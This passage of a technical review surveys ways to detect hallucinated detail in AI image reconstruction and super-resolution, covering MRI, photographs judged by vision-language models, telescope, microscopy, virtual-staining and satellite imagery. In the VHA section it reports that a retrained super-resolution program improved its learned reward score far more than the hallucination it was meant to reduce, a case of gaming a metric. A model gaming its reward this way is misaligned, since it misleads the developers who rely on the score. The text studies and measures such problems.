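It is also surprising that the detector found so many extrinsic errors, because they agree with the data by definition and the experts could not tell the false images from the baseline. If the false images had been as plausible as the baseline in every respect, no program could have beaten chance without access to the true image. The detector must have found some difference, either unusual anatomy or a trace left by the planting process. Its performance on real outputs suggests that it learned more than such traces.

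Ordinary scores are less promising for this purpose. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made tiny changes to fastMRI k-space data, designed to make a network add a short white line to the middle of the reconstructed brain or knee. The altered inputs looked the same as the originals, with an average SSIM of almost 1. The average SSIM between the normal and altered reconstructions ranged from 0.98 down to 0.68, depending on the network and the body part. The lower values reflect distortions well beyond the line, including false grooves in the brain and changes in the shape of the knee joint.

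They then tested whether someone without the true image could detect the change by comparing the network's output with a total variation reconstruction of the same data. They expected this reconstruction to be free of such errors. PSNR, SSIM and a normalised pixel error had almost the same distributions with and without the planted line, except for an odd cluster of low SSIM values for one network on brain scans.

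This is useful independent evidence against an easy safety check, but Buğday and colleagues did not count how often the line was visible. Attempts that failed to produce a visible line would make the two distributions look more alike. The team chose not to train a detector like HalluGen's because an attacker could adapt to it. That objection is weaker for hallucinations that arise by accident.

### SHAFE in a later reconstruction study

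The five researchers behind HalluGen have since used SHAFE to evaluate their own reconstruction method, *MPFlow* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It restores a coarse MRI scan with guidance from a sharper scan of another type from the same patient. The sharper scan can show some details that the coarse data leave uncertain, such as where a fold lies.

On brain scans enlarged fourfold, SHAFE (lower is better) was 0.278 for DPS and 0.170 for the full MPFlow. MPFlow scored 0.233 without the second scan or the search for a good starting point, and 0.171 with only the second scan added. SSIM and LPIPS also favoured the full MPFlow over DPS, but PSNR rounded to 23 decibels for both, so it didn't distinguish them. All these results are for 100 processing steps, which handicaps DPS. With 500 steps, DPS's SSIM rose from 0.69 to 0.79, level with MPFlow's 0.78 at 100, but the paper gives no SHAFE value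 for that setting.

MPFlow also improved the overlap between tumours outlined on the restored and true images, from 0.62 with DPS to 0.74. The researchers calculated the overlap on one dataset and SHAFE on another, so we can't use these results to check SHAFE against a measure of disease.

The MPFlow paper also raises a question about the HalluGen benchmark's clean images, which are outputs of DPS. The paper lists DPS among the methods that hallucinate, and it shows distorted brain folds in the output of earlier methods. The settings differ, and DPS ran for more steps in HalluGen. But if some of the clean images do contain hallucinations, the benchmark counts a correct warning about them as a false alarm, which would make every score, including SHAFE, look worse than it is.

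## Super-resolution of photographs: vision-language models as judges of false detail

False detail is much easier to identify in ordinary photographs than in brain scans, where the two experts whom Kim and colleagues asked to mark false patches agreed poorly. If a program enlarges a picture of a shop and garbles the lettering on the sign, anyone who sees the original can spot the error. Researchers who work on photographs can therefore collect thousands of human judgments cheaply and use them to test a score.

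Two teams have used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to judge how much of the detail that super-resolution programs add to photographs is false. The programs they study typically enlarge a photograph fourfold. Many recent ones are diffusion models, which fill in sharp detail where older networks leave blur, gaining realism but losing some accuracy.

### Rating an image from 1 to 5

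Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the small input, the enlarged output and the original photograph together. They prompted it to score the output from 1 (several severe hallucinations, such as invented objects or distorted faces) to 5 (none) and briefly explain the score. GPT-4o gave one enlarged park scene a 1 and explained that water had replaced the dry ground.

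The researchers always count content as a hallucination if it contradicts the low-resolution input. They count other false content only to the extent that a viewer would find it out of place, and they prompt GPT-4o to excuse blur and missing detail. This rule is sensible for a phone camera, but in a medical scan the most dangerous false structures are the ones that look natural.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, 11 people scored 276 outputs from three diffusion models, StableSR, SeeSR and PASD. GPT-4o's scores were typically no further from the group's average than an individual person's. This is a lenient test, because a judge who gave every image a 3 might also stay close to the average. A more informative measure, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human scores, was 0.54. This is moderate agreement, though Ren and colleagues describe the scores as closely aligned.

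Ren and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate 12,000 outputs, 3,000 from each of the three diffusion models and 3,000 from Swin2SR, a network that tends to blur uncertain detail. The ordinary scores had only weak rank correlations with these ratings, at 0.25 for squared error, 0.22 for SSIM and 0.17 for LPIPS. (PSNR would also get 0.25, because it ranks images in the same order as squared error.) For MUSIQ, a network that estimates image quality without a reference, the correlation was −0.23, so images with a higher MUSIQ score tended to contain more false detail. The strongest correlation was 0.35, for features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

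### Higher PSNR and more false detail

GPT-4o is too expensive to use throughout training, so Ren and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute. They retrained SeeSR and PASD for 200 steps with a reward for outputs whose CLIP or DINO features resembled those of the original photograph. SHAFE detected real errors in brain MRI best when it used a later version of DINO. A second reward, based on MUSIQ, discouraged blur.

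The table shows some of the results on the 3,000 test images. Higher is better in every column except LPIPS.

| Program | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | MUSIQ | Hallucination Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.04 | 0.704 | 19.9 | 4.67 |
| SeeSR | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| SeeSR, retrained with DINO and MUSIQ | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| SeeSR, retrained with squared error and MUSIQ | 25.63 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |
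| PASD | 23.55 | 0.369 | 65.5 | 2.54 |
| PASD, retrained with DINO and MUSIQ | 22.52 | 0.264 | 70.2 | 3.74 |

Retraining with DINO features improved the Hallucination Score of both programs but lowered their PSNR. Retraining with squared error instead had the opposite effect. SeeSR's PSNR rose by almost 2 decibels and its MUSIQ score also rose, but its Hallucination Score fell to 1.61, the worst in the table. A developer who relied on PSNR and MUSIQ would choose this version over the others. Checking LPIPS could have alerted the developer, because it was clearly worse than for the original SeeSR.

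The evidence that retraining reduced hallucinations comes only from GPT-4o's ratings, as no people rated the retrained programs' outputs. Ren and colleagues had also chosen the DINO and CLIP features for their agreement with GPT-4o's ratings, so some improvement in those ratings was likely.

Blur can also raise the Hallucination Score. When the researchers used only DINO's last layer as the reward, SeeSR's score reached 4.25, but its MUSIQ image-quality score dropped from 68.7 to 31.7. Bicubic interpolation, the blurriest method, has the best Hallucination Score in the table. It had the worst result in the FDA's CT test because sFRC penalizes lost detail, which the Hallucination Score prompt does not.

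### Questions about both images

A single rating does not show how much each error contributed to it. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgment into questions about particular details. The method, VQA-based Hallucination Assessment (VQA stands for visual question answering), uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model small enough to run on one graphics card.

The model first lists details in the original photograph, then writes a question and a short answer about each. It writes up to 18 questions, covering the scene, objects, text, colours, edges and textures. It then does the same for the enlarged output. Questions from the original can reveal details that the program lost or changed, and questions from the output can reveal details that it added.

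The method does not ask the model to answer the questions again. Instead, it measures how probable the prepared answer is when the model receives each image:

$$s(I)=\ell(I;q,a)-\ell(\varnothing;q,a)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the words or word fragments in answer a to question q. The second term is the same quantity computed without the image. Subtracting it prevents high scores for answers that anyone could guess, such as that grass is green.

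For an original x and an output x̂, the two directions are

$$F=\frac{1}{|Q_x|}\sum_{Q_x}\mathbf 1[s(x)>-2]\,\bigl(s(x)-s(\hat x)\bigr)$$

$$R=\frac{1}{|Q_{\hat x}|}\sum_{Q_{\hat x}}\mathbf 1[s(\hat x)>0]\,\max\bigl(0,\;s(\hat x)-s(x)-0.5\bigr)$$

and the final score is F + R, where higher means more hallucination. The symbol **1** leaves out questions whose answers have too little support in the image they came from. The margin of 0.5 in the second formula ignores small differences.

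Suppose a sign reads "open" in the original and "oven" in the output. The answer "open" might score 4 on the original and 1 on the output, adding 3 to the first sum. The answer "oven" might score 3 on the output and 0.5 on the original, adding 2 to the second sum. If each image has 18 questions and the rest add nothing, the final score is 5/18, or about 0.28. Averaging dilutes an error here too, though over 18 questions instead of 100,000 pixels. A false detail that no question covers adds nothing to the score. An answer that scores higher on the output than on the original can also cancel out a real loss in the first sum.

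### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Ryou and colleagues built a test set, VHA-bench, by shrinking 90 photographs fourfold and enlarging them again with each of six generative programs. Two hundred people each compared 54 of the 540 outputs with the originals and rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), which gave about 20 ratings per output. The researchers told them to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise.

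The table gives each score's rank correlation with the average human rating. A higher value means closer agreement.

| Score | What it uses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixels of both images | 0.162 |
| SSIM | Windows of both images | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | Network features of both images | 0.083 |
| DISTS | Network features of both images | 0.066 |
| DINO distance | Network features of both images | 0.081 |
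| CLIP distance | Network features of both images | 0.282 |
| A-FINE | Both images, plus an estimate of naturalness | 0.173 |
| MUSIQ | Output only | −0.008 |
| CLIP-IQA | Output only | 0.168 |
| Q-Insight | Output only | 0.080 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | Output only | 0.175 |
| DeQA-Score | Output only | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-VL, short rating prompt | Both images | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-VL, Hallucination Score prompt | Both images and the small input | 0.543 |
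| VHA | Questions about both images | 0.618 |
| VHA+ | Retrained DINO features of both images | 0.659 |

In one published example, PSNR is higher for an output that turns a building into a rock formation than for a more faithful one. In another, MUSIQ is higher for an output that changes a knitted texture.

As in the HalluGen benchmark, the low correlations may make PSNR and SSIM look weaker than they are, because the calculation pools 90 different scenes. Ryou and colleagues don't report how well the scores rank several programs on the same photograph.

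VHA and the older Hallucination Score prompt both used Qwen3-VL-8B, so VHA's lead does not show how GPT-4o would have done. The older prompt concentrates on added content, while Ryou and colleagues also count lost and altered content. Their thresholds are among the best of those they tried on VHA-bench itself, which favours VHA slightly. But even the least favourable threshold gave a correlation of 0.59, so tuning does not explain the whole lead.

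Asking questions from both the original and the output gave a correlation of 0.618, compared with 0.516 for questions from the original alone and 0.465 for questions from the output alone.

### A faster version for training

VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images, or about 15 hours for the whole of VHA-bench. Ryou and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network, VHA+, to predict its scores from the two images. VHA+ starts from DINO, extracts a list of features z from each image and measures the angle between the two lists:

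$$\hat h=\alpha\left(1-\frac{z_x\cdot z_{\hat x}}{\|z_x\|\,\|z_{\hat x}\|}\right)+\beta$$

Training adjusts α, β and DINO's last four processing blocks. VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds per pair, and its scores match people's judgments slightly better than VHA's do, even though it was trained on VHA's scores. Training on tens of thousands of photographs probably averaged out some of VHA's random errors. However, VHA+ gives only a number, with no list of questions to show what went wrong.

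Ryou and colleagues then used VHA+ and MUSIQ to retrain a super-resolution program called VOSR. On one test set, its VHA+ score improved by 31%, from 0.928 to 0.641, but its VHA score improved by only 7%, from 1.019 to 0.949 (lower is better for both). The gap suggests that VOSR partly learned to improve its VHA+ score without removing as much false detail, much as one knee MRI network raised its SSIM score without making lesions easier to detect. No one collected human ratings of the retrained program. Retraining with MUSIQ but not VHA+ made hallucination worse, raising the VHA score to 1.372, and lowered PSNR by 0.7 decibels.

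### Errors of the judge

Vision-language models can overlook errors that people see. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures that an AI model had generated from text. They added a clear mistake to each picture, such as an extra object or a misspelled sign, and reviewers checked the edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 then rated the faulty pictures.

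Even with the correct picture for comparison, the models gave perfect scores to between 22% and 30% of faulty pictures, and to only 30% to 36% of pictures with harmless changes. A perfect score therefore barely distinguished a harmless change from an error, though the models may still have taken off more points for errors. They had particular trouble catching misspelled text in this setting, which matters because altered lettering is a common fault in super-resolution.

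Results also depend on how the models are prompted. Without a correct picture for comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 46% of errors when asked for one overall score and 33% when asked to rate several named aspects separately. More reasoning did not reliably help. Khan and colleagues also found that a model sometimes described an error in its explanation without lowering the score. The order of the images can also matter, and *MJ1* (2026) added a training reward for giving the same answer after two images swap places.

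Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reveal such errors, because it can make the same mistake every time. Ren and colleagues ran GPT-4o six times on 3,000 images and found that its scores hardly varied. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the error rates may now be lower, but developers can't safely compare the new models' scores with the old ones.

Developers already report ratings from vision-language models beside the usual scores. *HarnessIR* (2026), a paper on restoring damaged photographs, gives one such rating for how well a method removes the damage and another for how faithfully it preserves the content. GPT-Image-2.5, a general image generator, scored 69.0 for removal but only 27.5 for fidelity, the lowest of the ten methods compared. It also ranked last on two older scores, PSNR and SSIM, but second best on LPIPS, a learned score.

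### Medical images

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Ryou and colleagues tested their scores on medical or scientific images. Both scores also need the original image.

The closest medical test is *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, in which Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate brain scans without a reference image. Eight volunteers had moved their heads on instruction during scanning, and three motion-correction methods had been applied to the results. GPT-4o received nine slices of each corrected scan and rated the remaining artifacts from none to severe. Its ratings correlated only weakly with a human evaluator's. In one case it gave a nearly perfect score to a network's output that had lost substantial anatomical detail, although it had been asked specifically whether the image looked too smooth. For moderate and severe movement, a score that compares each output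 with a motion-free scan correlated at 0.95 with the evaluator's ratings. However, the study measured motion artifacts, not invented structure.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, asked 23 models about the quality of medical images, some of them reconstructed by AI. The best model, GPT-5, answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 82.5% for experts and 62.5% for people without training. The models did worst on mild faults, averaging 56% correct. The questions were about visible problems such as noise and blur, so a false vessel that looked normal might not have affected the answers.

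*MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical vision-language model, Lingshu-32B, to rate edited and generated scans. The model's ratings agreed moderately with those of clinicians in 1,000 cases. Lingshu rates hallucinations and omissions separately only for tasks that combine images and text, not for edits that sharpen a scan or remove noise. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Lingshu answered only 51% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 38%.

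VHA's question method might also transfer poorly to scans, because a false fold in the brain or a thin extra vessel appears mostly as edges and texture. On photographs, questions about colours, edges and textures had a correlation of only 0.204 with human ratings, compared with 0.539 for questions about scenes, objects and text.

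## Telescopes, microscopes and satellites: checks for invented structure in other sciences

A false clump of stars or a false field boundary is also mostly edges and texture, so a vision-language model would probably be poor at detecting either. Researchers in astronomy, microscopy and satellite imaging more often check an output against a second recording of the same object, or against what the physics of the instrument allows.

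### Counting false clumps in galaxies

The atmosphere blurs every image a ground-based telescope takes. Deconvolution software tries to undo this using the point spread function, which describes how the blur spreads a single point of light. Schawinski (2017) reported in *Generative Adversarial Networks recover features in astrophysical images of galaxies* that a GAN could recover spiral arms and star-forming regions that ordinary deconvolution could not, because it had trained on similar galaxies. That training might also lead such a network to add a spiral arm to a galaxy that has none.

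In *Ground-based image deconvolution with Swin Transformer UNet*, Akhaury, Jablonka and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Hubble Space Telescope images that they had blurred and made noisy. They then applied it to real images of galaxies from the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Hubble had also photographed these galaxies from above the atmosphere, which gave the researchers an unusually good way to check for invented structure.

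Researchers who wanted to count clumps of young stars ran the same clump-finding program on a network's output and on the Hubble image. A clump in the output counted as false if its centre was more than five pixels from the centre of any Hubble clump. The number of false clumps was 4.16% of the total in the Hubble images, and the network missed 3.57% of the real ones.

The true error rates could be higher. A false clump within five pixels of a real one counted as correct, and the program did not count anything outside a galaxy's outline, including false objects in the empty sky. Akhaury and colleagues also looked through the apparent false clumps and removed those that seemed to be in the Hubble image but missed by the program, which is reasonable but depends on their judgment. Hubble had observed these galaxies through only one colour filter, so the network's images in two other colours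 had no matching reference.

The network had a higher SSIM than Firedec, an older deconvolution method, and also did better in the clump comparison, where its small structures overlapped more with those in the Hubble images. Akhaury and colleagues did not rely on squared error because background noise in the Hubble images biased it.

*Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) describes a test for false objects in empty sky. A galaxy-restoring network received 10,000 images that contained only noise, and inspection of the results found no false sources. If the images are independent, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. The test takes little effort and needs no reference image, but it doesn't show whether the network adds false clumps to real galaxies.

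### CHEM: errors beyond the usual margin

Counting clumps works only for objects that a program can recognise. CHEM, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to work for any kind of structure. It first splits the output and the true image into wavelets or shearlets, which are small patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. Each pattern has a coefficient for its strength in the image. A false edge concentrates in a few coefficients, while noise spreads over many.

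CHEM then sets a margin of error for each coefficient, using calibration images for which the truth is known. It chooses the margin R_j so that the network's error in coefficient j stays within it for about 99% of images. The score counts only the part of an error that exceeds the margin:

$$H_j=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl\{\bigl(|c_j(\hat x)-c_j(x)|-R_j\bigr)_+,\;\theta\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

Here c_j is the coefficient in the output x̂ or the true image x, the plus sign turns negative values into zero, and θ is a cap, set to 1. The final score is the average over all coefficients.

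The margins come with a guarantee from a statistical method called conformal prediction. With N calibration images and α set to 0.01,

$$\alpha-\frac{1}{N+1}\;\le\;P\bigl(|c_j(\hat x)-c_j(x)|>R_j\bigr)\;\le\;\alpha$$

CHEM's guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, whereas the Hallucination Index assumes Gaussian errors. But the calibration images and the new image must be independent draws from the same population, so the guarantee may fail for a different telescope or kind of galaxy. CHEM also needs the true image, so developers can use it to choose between networks but not to check a new observation.

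The guarantee covers how often errors exceed the margin, not how often the network hallucinates. Each network gets its own margins, and a less accurate network gets wider ones. Suppose that network A makes an error of 0.3 in one coefficient in one image out of 200, network B makes the same error in one out of 20, and both otherwise stay within 0.1. If the margin is the same for every image and must cover 99% of them, A's margin is 0.1 and its score for this coefficient is (0.3 − 0.1)/200, or 0.001. B's margin has to be 0.3, so its score is zero, although it makes the error ten times as often. CHEM therefore responds to rare, large errors and can miss a hallucination that a network produces regularly.

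Li and colleagues compared three networks on 2,232 test images of galaxies. A U-Net trained to reduce squared error produced visible false textures, which CHEM marked. Learnlets, a much smaller network built on learned wavelet-like filters, had a similar squared error but a much better CHEM score. After a certain point in training, the U-Net's CHEM score got worse even though its training loss kept falling.

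Training the U-Net to reduce absolute error instead of squared error lowered its CHEM score. Akhaury and colleagues counted false objects and found the same benefit for a U-Net, which is some independent support for CHEM.

In one example, CHEM's map concentrated on about 2% of the image, compared with 43% for a plain error map and 46% for the null-space map of Bhadra and colleagues. A smaller marked area is easier to inspect but not necessarily more accurate. When Li and colleagues took the top 1% of pixels from CHEM's map and from the null-space map, the two sets shared only about 6% to 10% of their pixels. This overlap is well above chance, but the two methods still mostly marked different places. Without planted errors, the comparison can't show which was right.

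### Blurring a microscope image back

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 to 300 nanometres. dSTORM, a form of super-resolution microscopy, gets around this limit by making a few fluorescent molecules light up at a time and locating each one. If too many neighbouring molecules light up together, the software can misplace them.

Culley, Albrecht and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative mapping and minimization of super-resolution optical imaging artifacts*, introduced SQUIRREL to find such errors. It blurs the super-resolution image S until its resolution matches that of an ordinary image D of the same sample, then compares the two. In simplified form, the error map is

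$$E=|D-G*S|$$

where G is the blur. *NanoJ*, a paper on the wider software package, explains the reasoning: both images should contain the same structure at different resolutions, so the ordinary one can serve as a trusted benchmark. Culley and colleagues tested the method on microtubules, the thin filaments of a cell's skeleton. The map showed large errors where filaments crossed or overlapped, which is where crowded molecules make dSTORM least reliable.

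SQUIRREL can detect a missing filament, a badly distorted one or a false one in an empty area. It cannot detect most errors smaller than the blur. Suppose the blur is a bell curve 250 nanometres wide at half its height, and the software splits one filament into two fainter ones 50 nanometres apart. After blurring, the brightness at the centre is only 2.7% lower than it should be, which noise could easily hide. If the two false filaments were 300 nanometres apart, the brightness there would be 63% lower. The small false split is effectively an extrinsic hallucination, because it agrees almost perfectly with the ordinary image.

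Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively mapping local quality of super-resolution microscopy by rolling Fourier ring correlation*, used simulated samples to find a second weakness in SQUIRREL, which assumes even lighting and the same blur everywhere. When they made the light bright in the centre and dim at the edges, the true error was 0.75 in the centre and 1.00 at the edges, but SQUIRREL gave 0.40 and 0.17, rating the worse region as the better one. Uneven focus also reversed the ranking.

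Zhao and colleagues' own method uses repeated observation. It makes one image from the odd-numbered frames of a recording and another from the even-numbered frames, then measures their local agreement with Fourier ring correlation, the formula behind sFRC. This revealed fine errors that SQUIRREL missed, but it did not detect a missing piece of filament, because both images had lost the same piece. SQUIRREL's error map did show that gap. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the two maps, though they acknowledge that even together, the maps can't reveal every error that the reconstruction method makes consistently.

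Another approach is to use a better benchmark. In *Sub-diffraction error mapping for localisation microscopy images*, Marsh, Costello and colleagues (2021) compare a localisation microscopy image with a second reconstruction of the same data, made by a method known to avoid the errors caused by crowded molecules. This lets them map errors smaller than an ordinary microscope can resolve.

Some benchmarks come from the same data as the image they are used to check. *High-Throughput Single-Molecule Microscopy with Adaptable Spatial Resolution Using Exchangeable Oligonucleotide Labels* describes a use of SQUIRREL in which the researchers computed each ordinary image from the same frames as the super-resolution image. A fault in those frames, such as a patch of poor labelling, would affect both images and might not appear in the error map.

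### Virtual stains and unaided pathologists

Pathologists normally stain thin slices of tissue with dyes to make the cells visible. In virtual staining, a network instead converts an image of the tissue's natural glow, called autofluorescence, into one that looks stained. If the network adds false abnormal cells or removes real ones, the pathologist may make the wrong diagnosis.

*Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (2024) introduced AQuA, a program from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that looks for hallucinations in virtually stained images without a chemically stained slide. AQuA converts the stained image back into an autofluorescence image, virtually stains the result, and repeats the cycle. A classifier then uses the series of images to decide whether the first stained image is acceptable. A single conversion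 back would be a weak check, since CycleGAN added tumours even though it was trained to recover the original image after a return conversion.

AQuA's accuracy was 99.8% in one test and 97.8% in another. PSNR and squared error could not separate the good images from the hallucinated ones, because the two groups' scores overlapped. In a blinded comparison, three pathologists working unaided accepted realistic hallucinations that AQuA detected.

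Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose AQuA caught every hallucination and wrongly rejected 0.2% of good images. If one image in 1,000 were hallucinated, about two out of three rejections would be false alarms. That might be acceptable, because virtual staining preserves the tissue and a laboratory could stain the few rejected samples chemically. UCLA's *AI Watching AI* proposes a similar role for AQuA, screening the staining network's images before they reach the pathologist. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published a revised version of the study in 2025 as *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*.

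*Detecting Hallucinations in Virtual Histology with Neural Precursors* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) proposes a different detector, which looks for early signs of hallucination inside the staining network.

### Sorting satellite pixels

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of the whole Earth, with pixels 10 metres wide at best. Many groups use super-resolution to sharpen these images. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution* (Aybar, Montero and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenSR-test to measure how much of the added detail is real. It pairs Sentinel-2 images with sharper images of the same places, taken on the same day by other instruments. The researchers aligned each pair, matched the brightness and discarded cloudy or faulty images.

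The benchmark compares three versions of each pixel: the Sentinel-2 image enlarged by simple interpolation (LR), the super-resolution output (SR) and the sharper reference (HR). It divides two distances by the gap between LR and HR:

$$d_{im}=\frac{|SR-HR|}{|LR-HR|},\qquad d_{om}=\frac{|SR-LR|}{|LR-HR|}$$

A small d_im means the output is close to the truth, and a small d_om means the program added little. From these, the benchmark calculates a score each for omission, improvement and hallucination:

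$$om=d_{om}+d_{im}\left(1-e^{-0.8H}\right),\qquad im=d_{im}+d_{om}\left(1-e^{-0.8H}\right)$$

$$ha=e^{-0.4\,d_{im}d_{om}},\qquad H=d_{im}+d_{om}-1$$

The lowest score determines the label. Suppose a pixel has a reflectance of 20% in the enlarged Sentinel-2 image and 30% in the reference, a gap of 10 points. The table shows four possible outputs.

| Output | d_im | d_om | Omission score | Improvement score | Hallucination score | Label |
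|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 | Improvement |
| 22% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | Omission |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 0.45 | Hallucination |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 0.45 | Hallucination |

An output of 33% is above the true value but still counts as an improvement, while an output of 34% counts as a hallucination. Aybar and colleagues chose the constants 0.8 and 0.4 to match the consensus of three experts, so the exact cutoff is a matter of judgment.

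The rule separates lost detail from invented detail, which PSNR, SSIM and sFRC do not. Its weakness is that it divides by the gap, so a small error can count as a hallucination when the gap is also small. If the enlarged pixel is 20.0% and the reference is 20.1%, the formula counts an output of 20.3% as a hallucination, although its 0.2-point error is a fifteenth of the 3-point error that counted as an improvement above.

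Aybar and colleagues tested three programs. The two generative ones hallucinated more than the third, SuperImage, on every dataset. SuperImage added about half as much fine detail and tended to omit detail instead. All three appeared to hallucinate more when the reference images came from the VENµS satellite, partly because those images were blurrier than their stated 5-metre resolution, so real detail in the output could count as false.

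Mühlhaus, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Super-Resolution Models for Real-World Sentinel-2 Applications*, tested whether sharper images help a program find the edges of farm fields. They compared EDiffSR, a diffusion model, with three networks trained to stay close to the original, including SwinIR and PFT. The PSNR and FID values in the table are for images sharpened from 20 to 10 metres, while the boundary scores, where 1 is perfect, are for images sharpened to 5 metres.

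| Method | PSNR (dB) | FID | Boundary score, 8 March | Boundary score, 18 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | – | 34.1 | 0.830 | 0.752 |
| SwinIR | 37.96 | 21.8 | 0.841 | 0.778 |
| PFT | 38.01 | 21.5 | 0.841 | 0.777 |
| EDiffSR | 34.08 | 17.2 | 0.793 | 0.704 |

EDiffSR had the best FID but located field boundaries less well than plain interpolation, because its false texture broke up the edges and created new ones. PSNR and SSIM correctly ranked it last among the four networks. FID ranked it behind the other networks too when the researchers sharpened images from 10 to 5 metres and used VENµS images for comparison, so its FID ranking depended on the test.

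### What a hospital would need

Astronomers can compare a ground-based image with one that Hubble took years earlier, because a galaxy hardly changes in that time. Images of a field from two satellites on the same day can also be compared, because the field looks much the same in both. Such comparisons are harder with patients, who breathe, move and may get better or worse between scans, and a second CT scan means more radiation. Hospitals also seldom follow a fast MRI scan with a slow one, although other scans from the same examination sometimes serve as a check.

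Repeated observation is easier to copy. A hospital could split the data from one scan in half, reconstruct each half and compare the results, much as Zhao and colleagues do with odd and even frames. But while a microscope may record thousands of frames, a fast MRI scan has no data to spare. Splitting a fourfold-accelerated scan would give two eightfold ones, and radiologists in the 2020 fastMRI challenge found eightfold images unacceptable. The comparison would also miss any false structure that the network adds every time, because it would appear in both reconstructions.

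SQUIRREL checks a microscopy output by blurring it back, much as MRI and CT developers check their outputs against the measured data. Both checks miss extrinsic hallucinations, but a microscopist can sometimes label the sample again or examine it with an electron microscope.
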